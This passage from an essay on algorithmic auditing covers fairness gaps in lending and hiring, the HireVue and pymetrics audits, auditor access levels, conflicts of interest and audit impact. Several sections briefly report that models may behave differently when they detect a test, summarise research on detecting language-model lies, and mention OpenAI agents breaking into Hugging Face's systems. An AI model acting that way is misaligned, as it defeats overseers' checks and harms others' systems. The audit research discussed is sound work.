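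ORCAA describes the same loop for hiring. If fewer women than men get interviews, the auditor checks whether the men more often have a relevant qualification, accounts for that and measures the gap again.

An ordinary borrower can understand the result, which isn't true of most statistical definitions of fairness. But accepting credit scores as a valid reason for the gap removed about three-quarters of it, and no calculation can show that accepting them was right. O'Neil's book links credit to wealth and wealth to race. In her slides, she calls deciding which reasons are valid a negotiation and suggests a balancing test. A regulator should probably make that decision, since a lender has an incentive to accept whatever reasons shrink its gap.

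A lender can also meet the one-point limit on average despite a large gap in one band. If rates were equal in the higher band but Black borrowers paid two points more in the lower one, the average gap would be 0.8 points and the lender would still pass. On a $20,000 loan, two points is about $400 in the first year. An auditor should therefore apply the limit to each band as well. The auditor should also compare how often the lender refuses each group, because a comparison of interest rates leaves out refused applicants.

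### Dials and redlines

An audit describes a system at one time, but the system and the people using it can change afterwards. O'Neil compares a deployed system to an aeroplane, which still needs a cockpit even though engineers test it before it leaves the factory. The audit's measures become the cockpit's dials, and the largest acceptable gaps become the redlines on them. In her account, auditors test the system before deployment and help to design its cockpit.

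ORCAA's slides give the example of Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements. Under the settlement, Meta compares the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who saw it, by race and gender. The targets tighten over time, and an independent monitor is involved. New York's hiring law requires a similar measurement each year but sets no threshold that the results must meet.

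An audit needs several measures because people can game a single number. O'Neil told the Super Data Science Podcast that she saw this happen in finance with value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 95 percent of days. It doesn't limit losses on the other 5 percent of days, so traders could hide their risk there.

In her note for the OECD, O'Neil wrote that nobody can comprehensively audit something as broad as ChatGPT or Facebook's news feed. She recommended taking one group and one harm at a time, such as teenagers and eating disorders. An audit of a public chatbot should therefore list each pair of group and harm it tested, so that readers don't assume it covered anything else.

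### What different kinds of access can show

An audit's measurements are only as good as the information behind them. An auditor may only be able to send the system questions, may get records of real people, or may be able to see the model and talk to its makers.

| Access | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from outside | Whether changing one detail, such as a name, changes the answer | What happened to real people, or whether the answers are genuine |
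| Data and outcomes | Error rates for each group, and whether the score measures what the deployer wants to know | Why the model makes its errors, or how it would treat cases not in the records |
| The model, documents and staff | Where a fault comes from, and what the makers already knew | How deployers use the output, unless the auditor also has their data |

Auditors have found a great deal by sending test cases to systems. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of public-facing algorithms, of which 21 focused on discrimination and 29 on distortion, such as a search engine favouring some news outlets. The review left out systems that don't face the public, and outsiders can't send test cases to most of those. Critics in Missouri got around this, according to Johnson and colleagues' study of campaigns against algorithms. Home care nurses filled in assessments for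 1,200 patients so that researchers could estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect the patients' care.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an auditor must at least be able to query the system for an audit to be informative. Queries work on any kind of model, reveal little of the company's technology and let an auditor try cases that haven't happened yet. Cen and Alur go too far in saying the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, because a company could give auditors false answers, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

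*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than seeing what goes into a system and what comes out. The health-care algorithm supports this view, although the researchers there needed patients' records rather than a view inside the model. Changing a patient's race in a query would have changed nothing, because race wasn't an input.

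The newest evidence suggests that the access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's workings it had access to.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. With reasonably large auditing networks, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because more queries give better estimates of the two averages.

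In another task, auditors had to catch a developer who answered a question with the model's response to a different question. Goyal and colleagues chose false answers that looked plausible. They scored the auditors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Their average rose to about 0.7 when they could see the model's raw score and all its internal layers.

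The last task was to detect lies by four language models. Auditors who had 3,000 transcripts but could not see inside the model scored 0.90, while those with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. But even with the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditors had not trained on. For one of these kinds, more access sometimes made the results worse.

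The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and Goyal and colleagues note that other auditing methods might do better with the same resources. Still, a city that wants to know whether a hiring tool treats two groups differently should probably ask for more records before it fights for access to the code. It also needs a way to check that the vendor's answers are genuine. For example, an auditor could compare them with the scores that employers received for the same applicants.

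Auditors often get much less than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported in January that outside evaluators of the most advanced models rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documentation. Some companies have since let evaluators inside, but even an auditor working in a company's offices can lack access to the main evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

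Companies usually refuse access to protect trade secrets. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, points out that regulators of medical devices and auditors of IT systems get full access, even though those industries have secrets too. Nearly three-quarters of the AI audits it reviewed were internal. Insiders have the deepest technical access, but internal audits are a poor substitute for outside scrutiny. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss, so nobody has a complete view.

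### The HireVue audit

O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, carried out one of the most disputed audits. In April and May 2020, it examined the use of HireVue's software to assess students and other people at the start of their careers. The software scored applicants in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability, from their recorded interview answers and their performance in games. Employers then interviewed the highest-ranked applicants, rejected the lowest and sent the rest to a human reviewer.

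ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also stated that the audit was not comprehensive and that the use examined was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case. The audit excluded custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales. ORCAA checked whether the software gave applicants the scores that trained reviewers or standard tests would have given them, which is a different question from whether high scorers did the job well.

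The auditors interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants. Through these interviews, they learned that HireVue sent about 5 percent of videos to human reviewers because they had too little content to score, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know".

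After checking that its training data contained enough of these short answers, HireVue began scoring them by algorithm, which closed the gap. ORCAA doesn't report whether the applicants did better or worse as a result. Equal rates of human review do little for an applicant whom a person would have scored more fairly. ORCAA also took HireVue's word that it had made this and other changes.

When HireVue (2021) announced the results, it quoted the favourable conclusion and said ORCAA had audited "a representative use case", although ORCAA had warned against that reading. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* accuses the company of misrepresenting the audit and of putting the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. It also objects that ORCAA relied on HireVue's documents without analysing the company's data or testing its models. Brookings suggests that, under proper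 standards, the work might count as a case study or review rather than an audit.

Brookings prefers an audit that researchers at Northeastern University did of pymetrics, the company that assesses applicants with games. The researchers examined data and source code for seven models, some chosen at random, without telling the company what they would test. They received their grant before delivering the results and kept the right to publish. They found that the company's process for building models met the legal standard, but they didn't disclose bias figures for the finished models.

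The critics are right about the HireVue audit's main weakness. ORCAA stated its limits honestly, but the headline conclusion was broad for an audit that relied so heavily on the company's own account. The interviews were still useful, because checking only the final scores could easily have missed the gap in who got a human reviewer.

Even the better audit would not have settled how pymetrics treated real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues later found shortfalls for Black applicants in some positions, but this doesn't mean the earlier auditors made a mistake. Those auditors checked seven models and the process behind them, and did not have years of results from 156 employers.

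### Who pays and who decides what to publish

ORCAA worked for HireVue, and HireVue announced that they would keep working together. Brookings recommends that an auditor have no other financial relationship with the company it audits and be paid before it delivers the results. An auditor that hopes for more work has a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody asks it to.

On the Super Data Science Podcast, O'Neil said that some competing auditors will "literally write whatever you want to hear for a fee", and that the fee is low because such work is easy. She compared the danger to that of the AAA ratings that agencies gave to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 crisis. O'Neil sells more expensive audits, so she has an interest in saying this, but auditors do have an incentive to please the clients who pay them.

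Voluntary audits also miss the companies that most need them. In AlgorithmWatch's *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, O'Neil said her clients tended to have good algorithms, while the makers of the really destructive ones would never hire her. She told the podcast that years before researchers published evidence of bias in Optum's health-care software, she warned the company's executives that their algorithms might be racist. She said they declined to pay for her help.

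Financial auditors face pressures in the other direction. Brookings points to professional standards, government oversight, the risk of a negligence lawsuit, and the loss of reputation when a client whose accounts they approved collapses. Algorithm auditors face little of this. A company rarely fails because its software discriminates, and the people harmed may never find out.

O'Neil told AlgorithmWatch that lawmakers should define explicitly what counts as, for example, a non-racist hiring algorithm, but she wrote in 2023 that no regulation can be very explicit about what an accountable algorithm looks like. These views are compatible if lawmakers write separate rules for hiring, lending and other uses. They could set the largest acceptable gap between groups in hiring, and auditors would still have to find out what else could go wrong at a particular employer.

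She also wants auditors to publish their methods, including the code, even when the results stay private. That would let other experts expose a worthless test, though it wouldn't tell an applicant whether a particular employer's software passed. Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, but they may try to withhold much more. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish.

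A city could avoid part of the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself and charging every deployer a fee in advance. It could then publish the findings and let the company request only narrow redactions. The auditors' next job would no longer depend on pleasing the company, though these steps would not make them competent.

### Whether audits change anything

Some audits have clearly had an effect. Many organisations that stopped selling or using facial recognition cited Gender Shades, an audit that found commercial systems less accurate for women and people with darker skin. Johnson and colleagues call large targeted audits highly effective. After independent investigators found flaws in software that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, its maker, Epic, rebuilt it with different inputs and a different target.

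But an audit was seldom the only pressure. Oregon stopped using a child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, and in those two weeks a US senator contacted the state about the tool. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to get a settlement. Because of how Johnson and colleagues chose their cases, they can't say how often an audit leads to nothing.

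Stopping a system also doesn't repair the harm it has done. In most of their cases where an organisation dropped an algorithm already in use, it didn't reconsider the earlier decisions. Employers didn't look again at rejected résumés, for example. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care it had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others. The Dutch government did better, paying €30,000 to each family its system had falsely accused of benefits fraud.

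O'Neil's work for the Illinois attorney general shows what an examiner can do with a company's data and the backing of a court. A payday lender had forced its customers to buy insurance, which she found was never used. She calculated that the loans, including the insurance, cost more than 500 percent a year, in a state with a limit of about 36 percent. The company settled, and she helped work out what it owed its customers. Her account is one-sided, but an auditor who could only query the lender's website would have had far less evidence.

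### What the screener should pass on

The screening form already contains much of what an auditor needs to plan the audit, so the city should send the auditor the answers along with the system's name.

| Answer on the form | What to test | Access to demand |
|---|---|---|
| People can't see their data or the reasons | A sample of individual results, for errors | The inputs and the formula for those people |
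| The system predicts a stand-in, such as cost for illness | Whether people with equal scores have equal needs | Scores matched with later outcomes, by group |
| Many organisations share a model or its data | Whether the same people lose everywhere | The vendor's records across its customers |
| The output shapes the deployer's own data | Results that don't depend on the system | Patrol logs, or outcomes for people the deployer refused |
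| A language model ranks or summarises people | Pairs of cases that differ in one detail | The deployer's version and instructions, with a log of real answers |

This would have meant asking for the formula behind Houston's teacher scores. For the health-care software, the patients' records would have been much more useful than the formula. If a city demanded the same access for every audit, it would sometimes fight over trade secrets it didn't need and at other times accept data that couldn't reveal the harm.

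The city should secure this access before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. If the vendor later withholds something, the auditor should list the questions the audit could not answer as a result, and the city should not record the system as cleared.
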